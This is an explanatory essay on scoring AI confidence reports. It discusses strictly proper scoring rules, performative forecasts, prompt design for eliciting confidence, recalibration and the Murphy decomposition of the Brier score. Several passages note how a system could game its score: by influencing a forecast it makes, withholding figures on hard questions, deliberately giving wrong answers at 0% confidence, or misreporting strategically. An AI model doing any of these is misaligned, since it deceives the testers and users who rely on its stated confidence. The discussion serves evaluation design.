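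Pruss (2022) notes that ordinary propriety, which lets another credence tie with the believer's own in expected score, is plausible but that strict propriety is harder to defend. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, show that ordinary propriety implies strict propriety under two further assumptions. One is additivity, meaning the total score is the sum of the scores for individual claims. The other is strict truth-directedness, meaning that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves its score.

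Suppose someone with credence p in a single claim expects a different credence q to do as well as p, and let r be any credence between p and q.

1. Judged by p, q does at least as well as r, because it ties with p and p does at least as well as anything. Judged by q, it also does at least as well as r, by ordinary propriety.
2. Expected loss is a straight line in the probability used to judge it. Since r lies between p and q, q must also do at least as well as r when judged by r.
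3. By ordinary propriety, r does at least as well as q when judged by r, so the two tie there. That is possible only if they also tie at p and at q.
4. Two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line, so q and r have the same loss if the claim is true and the same loss if it is false.

But q and r are different credences, so one is closer to 1 and must have the smaller loss if the claim is true. The supposed tie is therefore impossible. This result doesn't apply to marking answers only as right or wrong, because that ignores confidence and so isn't truth-directed.

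The proof reduces what a defender of strict propriety has to assume, but doesn't fully answer the circularity charge. Ordinary propriety still gives coherent credences special treatment, and Maher's linear rule violates even ordinary propriety. The charge is a serious problem for anyone trying to derive the laws of probability from accuracy alone. It matters much less to a developer who wants stated confidence to match the share of answers that are right, since that aim is reason enough to choose a strictly proper rule.

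### When ruling out a falsehood worsens the score

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object to the Brier score in particular. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, they imagine a detective with three suspects, of whom Tom is guilty. The detective's credences are 1/7 in Tom, 3/7 in Dick and 3/7 in Harry. New evidence clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so the credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The detective has ruled out a falsehood and become more confident in the truth, yet the Brier loss, summed over the three suspects, rises from 1.10 to 1.13.

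Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. The 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment counted against a stationary ether, but did not distinguish between the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true theory that there is no ether. They suppose that a scientist of the time gave the true theory a credence of 0.04 and each of the others 0.48. After the experiment, the scientist's Brier loss rises from 1.38 to 1.69. Because the credences are invented, the example shows that the problem could arise in a real episode, but not how often it did. The loss also does not always rise. A scientist who began with equal credences in three theories would reduce it from 0.67 to 0.50 by ruling out a false one.

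A common reply is that updating on evidence still improves *expected* accuracy, and that the detective was just unlucky. Lewis and Fallis answer that nothing about the evidence was misleading. Jeffrey Dunn argues that the detective is worse off in one respect, because the credence in falsehoods that was spread over two suspects is now concentrated on one. Lewis and Fallis accept that this can be a drawback, but deny that it outweighs the progress.

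The log score for the whole set of suspects avoids the problem because it depends only on the credence in the guilty one. As that credence rises, the loss falls from 1.95 to 1.39. But the log score loses this advantage when a system reports only its confidence in its own answer. Suppose the system names Dick both times. Its confidence in a wrong answer rises from 3/7 to 3/4, so its Brier loss rises from 0.18 to 0.56 and its log loss from 0.56 to 1.39. The larger penalty seems right here, since a user who relies on the answer is now more likely to accuse the wrong man. The objection is a good reason not to treat the Brier score as a complete measure of scientific progress, but a weak reason not to use it for confidence reports.

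### Near misses and the fear of error

Graham Oddie objects that accuracy ignores how close a false answer is to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. One person splits their credence equally between two stars and three, and another is certain that there are two. Oddie holds that the second person is closer to the truth, but that person's Brier loss over the possibilities of one, two and three stars is higher, at 2 against 1.5.

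Oddie concludes that no proper score of the usual kind can handle closeness to the truth. Dunn, in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, and Miriam Schoenfield dispute that conclusion. Dunn proposes giving some claims more weight than others. In the flag example, one could also score each person's credence in the true claim "there are at most two stars" and count that score three times. The first person's loss becomes 2.25 and the second's stays at 2, so the second person does better, as Oddie wanted. The rule remains strictly proper because the weights are fixed in advance.

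The same method works for a model that gives dates. With a single confidence report, an answer that is one year out scores the same as one that is a century out. If near misses are useful, the tester can also ask for the probability that the answer is within ten years of the truth, and score that too.

William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are different goals, and that people may reasonably weigh them differently. For all-or-nothing beliefs, the weighting changes what one should believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −2, a person should believe a claim only if their credence in it is above 2/3. If the scores are 2 and −3, the threshold drops to 0.6. Someone with a credence of 0.65 should suspend judgment in the first case and believe in the second.

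A developer who fears errors might try to build the same preference into a confidence score by doubling the Brier loss for wrong answers. The expected loss would then be

p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q²

which is lowest at q = p/(2 − p). A system with an 80% chance of being right would do best by reporting 67%, so the rule would reward over-hedging. Ben Levinstein made a related point in 2018, that a measure stops being strictly proper if the importance of a claim depends on how the world turns out. A developer can safely give medical questions more weight than trivia, but cannot give wrong answers more weight than right ones in this way.

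Joyce finds a slight form of James's disagreement even among strictly proper rules. Suppose an urn holds nine white balls and one black. Someone has a credence of 0.10 that the next ball drawn will be black, and it is. A pill would randomly move that credence to 0.09 or 0.11. On average, the pill would slightly worsen the credence's Brier score but slightly improve its spherical score. Joyce suggests that people who think beliefs should change only in response to evidence will therefore prefer rules like Brier. Both changes in score are only about 0.0001, so they are of little practical use in choosing a rule.

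In his work on epistemic risk, Pettigrew argues that people may reasonably differ in the credences they start with, before they have evidence. A cautious person may start closer to the middle than a bold one, but both should then update in the same way. On this view, two people with the same evidence can reasonably hedge by different amounts, even though a strictly proper rule gives both the same reason to report what they believe.

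### When the report changes the outcome

The proofs that honest reports score best assume that a report doesn't affect the outcome it is about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie devised cases in which the accuracy argument for coherent credences fails. In one such case from the encyclopedia, a mind reader controls whether a claim is true. If your credence is 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, the mind reader makes the claim true. If you have any other credences, the mind reader makes the claim false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Credences of 0.8 and 0.1 are incoherent because they don't sum to 1, but their Brier loss is only 0.05, while any coherent credences have a loss of at least 0.5.

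Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the favoured pair is the rational one here and limit the dominance argument to cases where beliefs don't affect the facts. Jason Konek and Levinstein reply that beliefs should fit the world, so one shouldn't choose them for their effects, as one chooses actions. Caie takes such cases as a reason to reject the accuracy-based argument for coherence.

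The same thing can happen without a mind reader. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that influence the events they predict, such as a public prediction of a bank run. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is honest but another has a better expected score.

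In their simplest model, the chance of an event rises in a straight line with the forecast. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a software team will finish a release by Friday, and encouraging forecasts make the team work harder, so that a forecast of q makes the chance of finishing 0.525 + 0.25q.

| Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
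| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.210 |

The only honest forecast is 0.7, but 0.8 has the best expected score. A forecast of 0.9, which overstates the chance by 15 percentage points, has the same expected score as 0.7. The expected Brier loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the resulting chance, plus that chance times one minus itself. Moving the forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.006 to the first part but takes 0.011 off the second, because the outcome becomes more predictable. In this model, some small misreport improves the expected score unless the honest forecast is 0, 0.5 or 1. When the forecast is self-fulfilling, moving it away from 0.5 improves the expected score, so the rule rewards too little hedging. If the team relaxed after good news instead, a system whose honest forecast was above 0.5 would improve its expected score by understating it.

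There may also be several honest forecasts. In the paper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss (0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%), so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one under which the bank will probably survive to the one under which it will probably suffer a run.

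Choosing a different rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules can bring the report with the best expected score arbitrarily close to honest, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under these rules the penalty for the same small misreport must vary enormously with the probability, which makes them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee near-honest reports. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

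Another remedy is to train the system by repeatedly fitting its next forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one, treating those outcomes as fixed. The system then has nothing to gain from influencing them. In the software example, a first forecast of 0.8 is followed by forecasts of 0.725, 0.706 and 0.702, which settle at the honest 0.7.

Most factual questions don't have this problem, since stating 90% confidence in a poet's birthplace doesn't change where the poet was born. The danger is greater when a system predicts whether it will complete a task, because it can influence the result. A system that chooses its own answers can also give a deliberately absurd one, report 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. That report is honest but useless, so a confidence score needs to be used alongside a measure of answer quality.

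### Whether a language model has credences

All these arguments are about agents with beliefs, and it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that when scientists say a model has a certain credence, they generally mean it literally. They also argue that it is at least plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have them, Keeling and Street argue, the methods researchers use to measure these credences may not track them, in which case most published statements about them would be false.

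Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), suggest what better evidence would look like. They propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents its beliefs:

- *Accuracy*: it should tend to match the facts in areas the model knows about.
- *Coherence*: the values it gives to related claims should fit together.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
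- *Use*: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a model has a credence. Many internal structures could be roughly coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein also consider whether a structure is accurate and whether the model uses it to help pick out the plausible candidates. By these standards, a sensible-looking percentage in a model's answer is weak evidence of a credence, because the model might have learned which figures usually accompany which kinds of question without using any such estimate elsewhere.

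A proper score still measures something useful even if there is no credence behind the report. Levinstein, building on a theorem by Mark Schervish, shows that you get a proper score by averaging the losses from the decisions a credence might lead to. The same calculation works for a printed number that people act on.

Suppose each user relies on an answer only if the reported confidence q is above some threshold t, which depends on what is at stake for them. Relying on a wrong answer costs t and rejecting a right one costs 1 − t, so a user who knew the true chance of being right would rely on the answer exactly when that chance was above t. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost is

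q²/2 if the answer is wrong
(1 − q)²/2 if the answer is right

This is half the Brier score. The log score comes from a population of decisions with much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Neither calculation depends on what, if anything, the model believes.

Strategic misreporting, unlike over-hedging, requires a model to have a credence that differs from its report. A developer can show that a model over-hedges by comparing its reported confidence with how often it is right. To show that it misreports strategically, the developer would also need evidence of that difference.

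## Asking the model for a confidence figure

To find out whether a language model over-hedges, a developer has to prompt it for confidence figures and compare them with how often its answers are right. Small differences in the prompt can change those figures a lot without making the answers any more or less likely to be right, so the score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Which event the figure describes

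The question "How confident are you?" doesn't specify which event the probability is for. Suppose a model answers a history question with a paragraph that makes five claims, one of which is the date the user wanted. Each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, so the chance that the whole paragraph is free of errors is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the model takes the question to be about the date, its honest report is 90%. A marker who fails any paragraph that contains a mistake would penalize that report as overconfident, adding (0.90 − 0.59)², or 0.096, to the expected Brier loss, even though 90% is the right confidence for the date. If the marker checks only the date, the same report avoids this penalty. The score has a clear meaning only if the prompt and the marker refer to the same event.

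The appropriate confidence figure also depends on when the model is asked. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, distinguish the chance that a model will get a question right, which it can state before it starts, from the chance that a particular finished answer is right. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 70% of the time. Three quarters of its attempts go smoothly, and 90% of those are right. The rest run into visible trouble, and only 10% of those are right. Before starting, the honest figure is 70%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. After finishing, it is 90% for a smooth attempt and 10% for a troubled one, and the expected loss is 0.09. Both sets of reports are honest and calibrated, but the later ones draw on more evidence, so their lower loss doesn't show that a model questioned afterwards hedges better than one questioned beforehand.

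The early figure helps in deciding whether to pass a question to a stronger model before generating an answer. Li and colleagues trained a model to state it in about ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. "Confidence report" here means the later figure, which helps a user decide whether to rely on an answer they already have. Some projects, such as CALIBER, work on both.

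### The scale and the wording

For a test on poets' birthplaces, a prompt for the later figure might read:

> Here are a question and your earlier answer. A marker will accept the answer only if it names the same town as a fixed key. What is the probability that the marker will accept it? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means the marker is certain to reject the answer, 50 means acceptance and rejection are equally likely, and 100 means the marker is certain to accept it.

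The question and answer would follow. The prompt states the marking standard because the score depends on what the marker accepts, and it defines the midpoint because many prompts leave the bottom of the scale ambiguous. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) asks models that mark educational assessments, "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" This question specifies the event exactly, but the prompt defines 0 as "no confidence". A model with no idea whether a statement is true has no confidence in its answer but a 50% chance of being right, so it could reasonably write either 0 or 50. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by defining 0 as certainly incorrect.

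The range of the confidence scale also affects the reports. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave seven models the same questions with scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to each model's ability at the task. A score of 1 means that the reports used all the available information. Every model scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale.

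The improvement in calibration is less convincing. On one multiple-choice test, the average gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with the shorter scale when Dai and Wang grouped the reports into equal-width bins. When they put equal numbers of answers in each bin, the gap fell only from 0.051 to 0.048, so most of the apparent gain came from the binning.

A 0–20 scale is coarse at the top, where the last two steps stand for 95% and 100%. A model with a 99% chance of being right has to round to one of them. Rounding down raises its expected log loss from 0.056 to 0.081, and rounding up makes it infinite unless the tester clips the reports. The 0–20 scale is therefore a poor match for the log score if the difference between 95% and 99% matters.

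Unusual ranges gave worse results. When Dai and Wang set the scale to run from 60 to 100, the models still wrote numbers near the top. A reply of 90 means 0.90 on the usual scale, but on this one it is three quarters of the way up and converts to 0.75. A model that writes 90 without adjusting to the new scale therefore appears more cautious. All six models in this experiment also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the range.

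### One turn or two

Asking for the answer and the confidence figure in a single reply takes less compute than asking for them separately. The order matters because a model that writes its confidence first is rating an answer it hasn't yet produced. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* describes a reply format with numbered fields that puts confidence after the judgment and its justification.

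The alternative is to show the model its finished answer in a second turn. In an example from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model chooses among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

A confidence instruction written for a second turn can fail badly when used in the first. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions. With a plain request for a percentage after the answer, five of them got between 59% and 76% right. With the ten-phrase instruction, their accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%, and Cacioli's program could read fewer than a third of the replies from the other two. The instruction forbade reasoning and referred to "the answer above", but the model had not yet answered.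 The missing answer is a plausible cause of the failures, though Cacioli doesn't isolate the cause.

### Replies without a usable figure

In a pilot, Dai and Wang found that about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt didn't require a whole number. A tester can accept decimals and take the midpoint of a range, but should set that rule before seeing any scores.

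Many researchers drop the replies they can't read. That is harmless only if unreadable replies are equally common among right and wrong answers. In Cacioli's percentage test, the program couldn't read 18.8% of the right answers and 10.1% of the wrong ones. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, dropping replies at those rates leaves 568 right answers and 270 wrong ones. Its measured accuracy falls from 70% to 67.8%, so it looks slightly more overconfident than it is.

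Dropping replies that lack a figure can also reward a model for withholding one. Suppose a model would honestly report 90% on 800 questions and 50% on another 200, for an average expected Brier loss of 0.122. By giving no figure on the 200 hard questions, it would cut its average to 0.09. Counting every missing figure as 50% removes this advantage. A missing figure then adds a loss of 0.25, the same as a stated 50%, so withholding one can't beat an honest report on average.

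If the model declines to answer the question, there is no answer for a confidence figure to apply to. Testers should count these refusals separately and score them as abstentions.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

A strictly proper scoring rule favours honesty only if the reporter has a probability, understands the scale and aims for the best expected score. Scoring a model after training doesn't give it that aim, but the tester could try to supply it by describing the rule in the prompt. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this on four medical diagnosis tasks with 200 cases each, telling the models that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5, in two reasoning settings, and for DeepSeek R1, the reports typically shifted by 0.07 to 0.11, about as much as they varied when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt.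 The reports of a smaller model, Llama-4 Scout, shifted by 0.22, more than twice their usual variation. The comparison doesn't show whether those reports became more honest.

Yamin and colleagues also examined whether the stated probabilities reflect what guides the models' decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the same patient, with the option of deferring. If the stated probability included everything the model could tell about the patient, also knowing its decision wouldn't help predict who was ill. A statistical test found that the decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Using it cut the squared error of predictions by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, with wide margins of error, and by 15% for Llama. The stated probabilities therefore leave something out, but not much in the stronger models. The researchers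 point out that a model could pass such a test and still be misreporting deliberately.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* describes a 2025 pilot of a different approach, in which a model bets fictional coins on its own predictions. Predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by tiny bets were much less reliable. The size of a bet therefore indicates how reliable a prediction is, but it isn't a probability. At even odds, anyone who wants to maximize expected winnings should stake everything on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, just as the linear rule favours a report of 100%. The tester would have to use questions with known answers to convert stakes into probabilities.

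### What happens when people are paid for honesty

Economists and psychologists usually assume that people in their experiments prefer more money to less, but even with that assumption, honest reports are hard to get. One reason is people's attitudes to risk. Murphy and Winkler calculated that a risk-averse forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely may do best by reporting about 64%.

Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed a way to correct reported probabilities in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009). They had people report on events with known probabilities, measured how far each person's reports strayed from them, and adjusted that person's other reports accordingly. If someone reports 64% for an event with a known chance of 90%, then a 64% report from that person about another event probably also means 90%.

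People may also misreport their confidence for reasons other than risk aversion. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a scheme that pays people in chances of winning a fixed prize, which in theory makes their attitude to risk irrelevant. Giving participants detailed information about the incentives led to more false reports, which tended towards the middle of the scale.

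The causes may not apply to language models, which receive no payment and whose untrained reports usually err towards certainty. But the experiments are a good reason to test whether explaining a scoring rule helps. Offerman's correction applies well to models because it doesn't depend on knowing why reports are distorted. Models are also easier to study than people in one respect. Asking people for a probability can influence what they do next, but Yamin and colleagues could ask a model for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

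### Figures that bunch near the top

Researchers have known about the tendency towards high figures for years. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues tried to counter it by having models consider several possible answers before giving a figure, and in 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues combined the figures from several replies. Newer models still tend to give one of a few high numbers.

On the 0–100 scale, Dai and Wang's six main models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

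Smaller models can be worse. In Cacioli's test, an average of 91.7% of the readable figures were 95 or above, and two of the seven models never gave a figure below 50. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the occasional lower figure carried a little information. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of their reports were below 0.5, and wrong answers got high figures too. This bunching at high figures can survive training, because training can reward a low figure only when the model states one, which it rarely does.

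Long answers don't solve the problem. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic to 2,403 on expert-level science. For models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence showed no correlation with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most noticeably OpenAI's gpt-oss family on the hardest questions. These results call for caution because the researchers' summary measure gives a bin with a few answers the same weight as one with thousands, which makes it noisy when the confidence figures cluster together.

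Müller and colleagues got much better results without asking for a figure. They had each model answer ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. This share tracked accuracy well and reflected differences in difficulty that the stated figures didn't show. However, the method requires ten answers instead of one and fails when a model keeps making the same mistake.

### An accuracy signal that the figure leaves out

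Miao and Ungar looked for this missing information inside three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. While a model processes text, its internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

The researchers had the models answer each question 50 times. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the share of right answers from the activations just before the answer began. They fitted a second formula to predict the confidence the model stated when a separate prompt asked only for its confidence. Each formula's prediction rises fastest along one direction in activation space.

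In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the most detailed results, the first formula explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two directions were almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in such a large space would have a similar cosine. Comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity gave a similar result, with average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

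The confidence direction also affects what the model writes. Miao and Ungar pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along it and raised the average confidence the model stated on maths problems from 18% to 86%. They conclude that the models have usable information about their own accuracy but don't draw on it properly when stating a figure.

That conclusion fits the evidence, but the right angle alone doesn't prove it. Activations along two directions at right angles can still rise and fall together from one question to the next if the features they track tend to occur together. It is also unclear whether larger models have the same structure.

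When Miao and Ungar asked only for confidence, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When they asked for a solution as well, the directions were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt puts the confidence figure before the working, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so the effect seems to come from the instruction to do both tasks. This is a reason to ask for confidence separately where the budget allows.

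### What the prompt alone can cost

Suppose a model gives the same answers to a set of questions under two prompts, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model reports 95% confidence in every answer under prompt A and 70% under prompt B.

| | Prompt A: reports 95% | Prompt B: reports 70% | Loss due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier loss | 0.2725 | 0.2100 | 0.0625 |
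| Expected log loss | 0.935 | 0.611 | 0.324 |

Under prompt A, the model does worse than if it had reported 50% every time, which would give a Brier loss of 0.25. It also does worse than a weaker model that is right only 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, for a loss of 0.24. Under prompt B, it would do better than both. A ranking based on a single prompt could therefore put the weaker model first, and readers couldn't tell from the published scores that the prompt was the reason.

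### Checking and recalibrating the figures

A simple first check is to look at the figures before scoring them. Cacioli rejects a set of reports if it contains fewer than three different values, or if more than 95% of the reports fall on the same side of 50%. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and an excellent model could fail the second one on an easy test even if its reports were accurate, but a set that fails should be examined more closely.

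Next, the tester can repeat the same prompt in fresh conversations, then try two or three rewordings that name the same event. If the rewordings move the figures more than plain repetition does, as happened with Llama when Yamin and colleagues mentioned squared error, the score depends on the wording. Random variation also affects the score. If a model's reports vary around the right probability with a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected Brier loss rises by 0.01. Averaging five independent reports cuts that increase to 0.002.

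The tester should also vary the scale, for example by comparing 0–20 with 0–100, or ask for the probability that the answer is wrong. Once converted to the same scale, the figures should roughly agree. If a model gives its answer a 95% chance of being right under one prompt and a 30% chance of being wrong under another, at least one of the figures is unreliable.

Recalibration can then correct a consistent error. The tester sets aside some questions with known answers, finds the share of right answers at each stated figure, and substitutes that share whenever the figure appears on new questions. If Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, replacing 100 with 79 would reduce the expected Brier loss on them from 0.21 to 0.166 and the expected log loss from infinity to 0.51. For figures that rarely appear, the tester can fit a curve that never slopes downwards, a method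 called isotonic regression. The tester must score the correction on different questions from those used to fit it, or the correction will look better than it is.

Recalibration can't recover distinctions that the model didn't report. Suppose that half of the answers under prompt A have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 50%, and that the model reports 95% for all of them. Replacing 95% with 70% cuts the average Brier loss from 0.2725 to 0.21. Separate reports of 90% and 50% would have reduced it to 0.17, but recalibration can't achieve this because it changes every 95% to the same number.

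A corrected figure depends on the tester's table as well as the model's report. Users may care only about the corrected figure, but anyone judging how well the model itself hedges also needs the loss before correction. The table holds only for the prompt, scale and kind of question used to fit it, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit it again.

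## Scoring a set of reports and reading the result

A tester who has a confidence figure and a mark for every answer can compute the losses and average them. The average is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A Brier score of 0.2 is poor for a system that is right 95% of the time but good for one that is right half the time.

### Baselines

Two simple baselines for the Brier score, where lower is better, are 0.25 for always stating 50% and 0.1875 for guessing at random among four options and stating 25%. A system that is right half the time and always states 50% scores worse than the random guesser, although it gets twice as many answers right, because the guesser's failures are easier to predict.

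A fairer baseline for a particular system is a constant report equal to its own accuracy. If a share *a* of the answers is right, that report scores a(1 − a). To do better, the system must give higher confidence to answers more likely to be right. The comparison involves some hindsight, because a system's exact accuracy on a test is known only afterward. It is also a bad basis for a leaderboard. A system that is right 90% of the time could deliberately give some wrong answers at 0% confidence, which would bring its accuracy closer to one half and make its baseline much easier to beat.

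### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose a system gives N answers using K different confidence figures. It states the figure Pₖ for nₖ answers, and a share aₖ of those are right. If ā is its overall accuracy, then

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first term is reliability, the second is resolution, and the third is uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, and a calibrated system has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between the confidence figures, and higher resolution lowers the loss. Uncertainty is the score of the constant report described above.

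The split follows from the algebra that proves the Brier score proper, applied to one group of answers at a time. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the average loss among answers reported with confidence Pₖ as (Pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging the first term across groups gives reliability. Averaging the second gives uncertainty minus resolution, because the more the groups differ in accuracy, the closer they are to being entirely right or entirely wrong.

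Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the terms are also differences between scores. Reliability is exactly how much recalibrating the reports lowers the loss on the questions used to fit the recalibration. Resolution is how much lower the loss of the recalibrated reports is than that of the constant report. The same subtractions work for the log score.

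Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 60%, so uncertainty is 0.24 no matter how it reports its confidence.

| Reports on easy and hard questions | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Constant: 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident: 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.09 | 0.199 |

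The constant report is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. The overconfident reports overstate the chance of being right on every question, by 30 percentage points on the hard ones, but they still show which answers are more likely to be right. Hedging equally on every question can therefore score worse than overconfidence that separates easy questions from hard ones, even under a strictly proper rule. But if the system stated 100% on the easy questions and more than about 71% on the hard ones, it would score worse than the constant report.

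Some users would rank these reports differently. Someone who relies only on answers with at least 70% confidence would have none to use from the constant report, while the answers they would use from the overconfident report are right 90% of the time. But someone who needs answers to be right 95% of the time would also rely on those answers, which aren't accurate enough for them, so the constant report is safer for that person.

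The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. It gives 0.468 to the honest reports, 0.632 to the overconfident ones and 0.673 to the constant one. If the overconfident system stated 99.9% instead of 99% on the easy questions, its log loss would rise to 0.743 and it would come last, but its Brier score would hardly change.

### The split on real reports

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, computed the three terms for two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. These are the results for the confidence stated by Qwen3-14B:

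| Test | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, meaning that it beats the constant report. Qwen's confidence meets that standard only on TriviaQA, and only narrowly. On SimpleQA-Verified, where fewer than 7% of its answers were right, recalibration could remove nearly all of the excess loss. But the recalibrated system would report roughly 7% confidence in every answer, because the original figures hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

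A formula that Xi and colleagues fitted to the model's internal activations did much better. On TriviaQA, its resolution was 0.116, about twice that of the stated figures, and its Brier score was 0.081. This agrees with what Miao and Ungar found inside other models.

The three terms in the table don't add up exactly to the Brier score. On NQ-open they sum to 0.433, not 0.416, because the researchers grouped the reports into ten bins. Siegert explains that replacing each report with its bin's average creates a new set of reports with a different Brier score, and that the three terms describe this new set.

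Language models often report so few distinct confidence values that bins are unnecessary. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that one model used only eight values when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A tester can treat each value as its own group, which makes the split exact.

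Small groups also distort the reliability and resolution terms. If a system never states the same figure twice, every group contains one answer and is either 100% or 0% right. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the system reported. Milder distortion is common. A perfectly calibrated system that spreads 200 answers over 20 figures would typically show a reliability term of about 0.015 through chance alone. Resolution rises too, so *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split overstates what recalibration could achieve.

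### Why ECE favours the constant report

Many AI papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of, or alongside, a proper score. To compute it, the tester groups the reports into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With unlimited questions like those above, the honest reports and the constant one would both have an ECE of zero, and the overconfident ones would have an ECE of 0.195. ECE doesn't measure resolution, which is how well the reports separate easy questions from hard ones.

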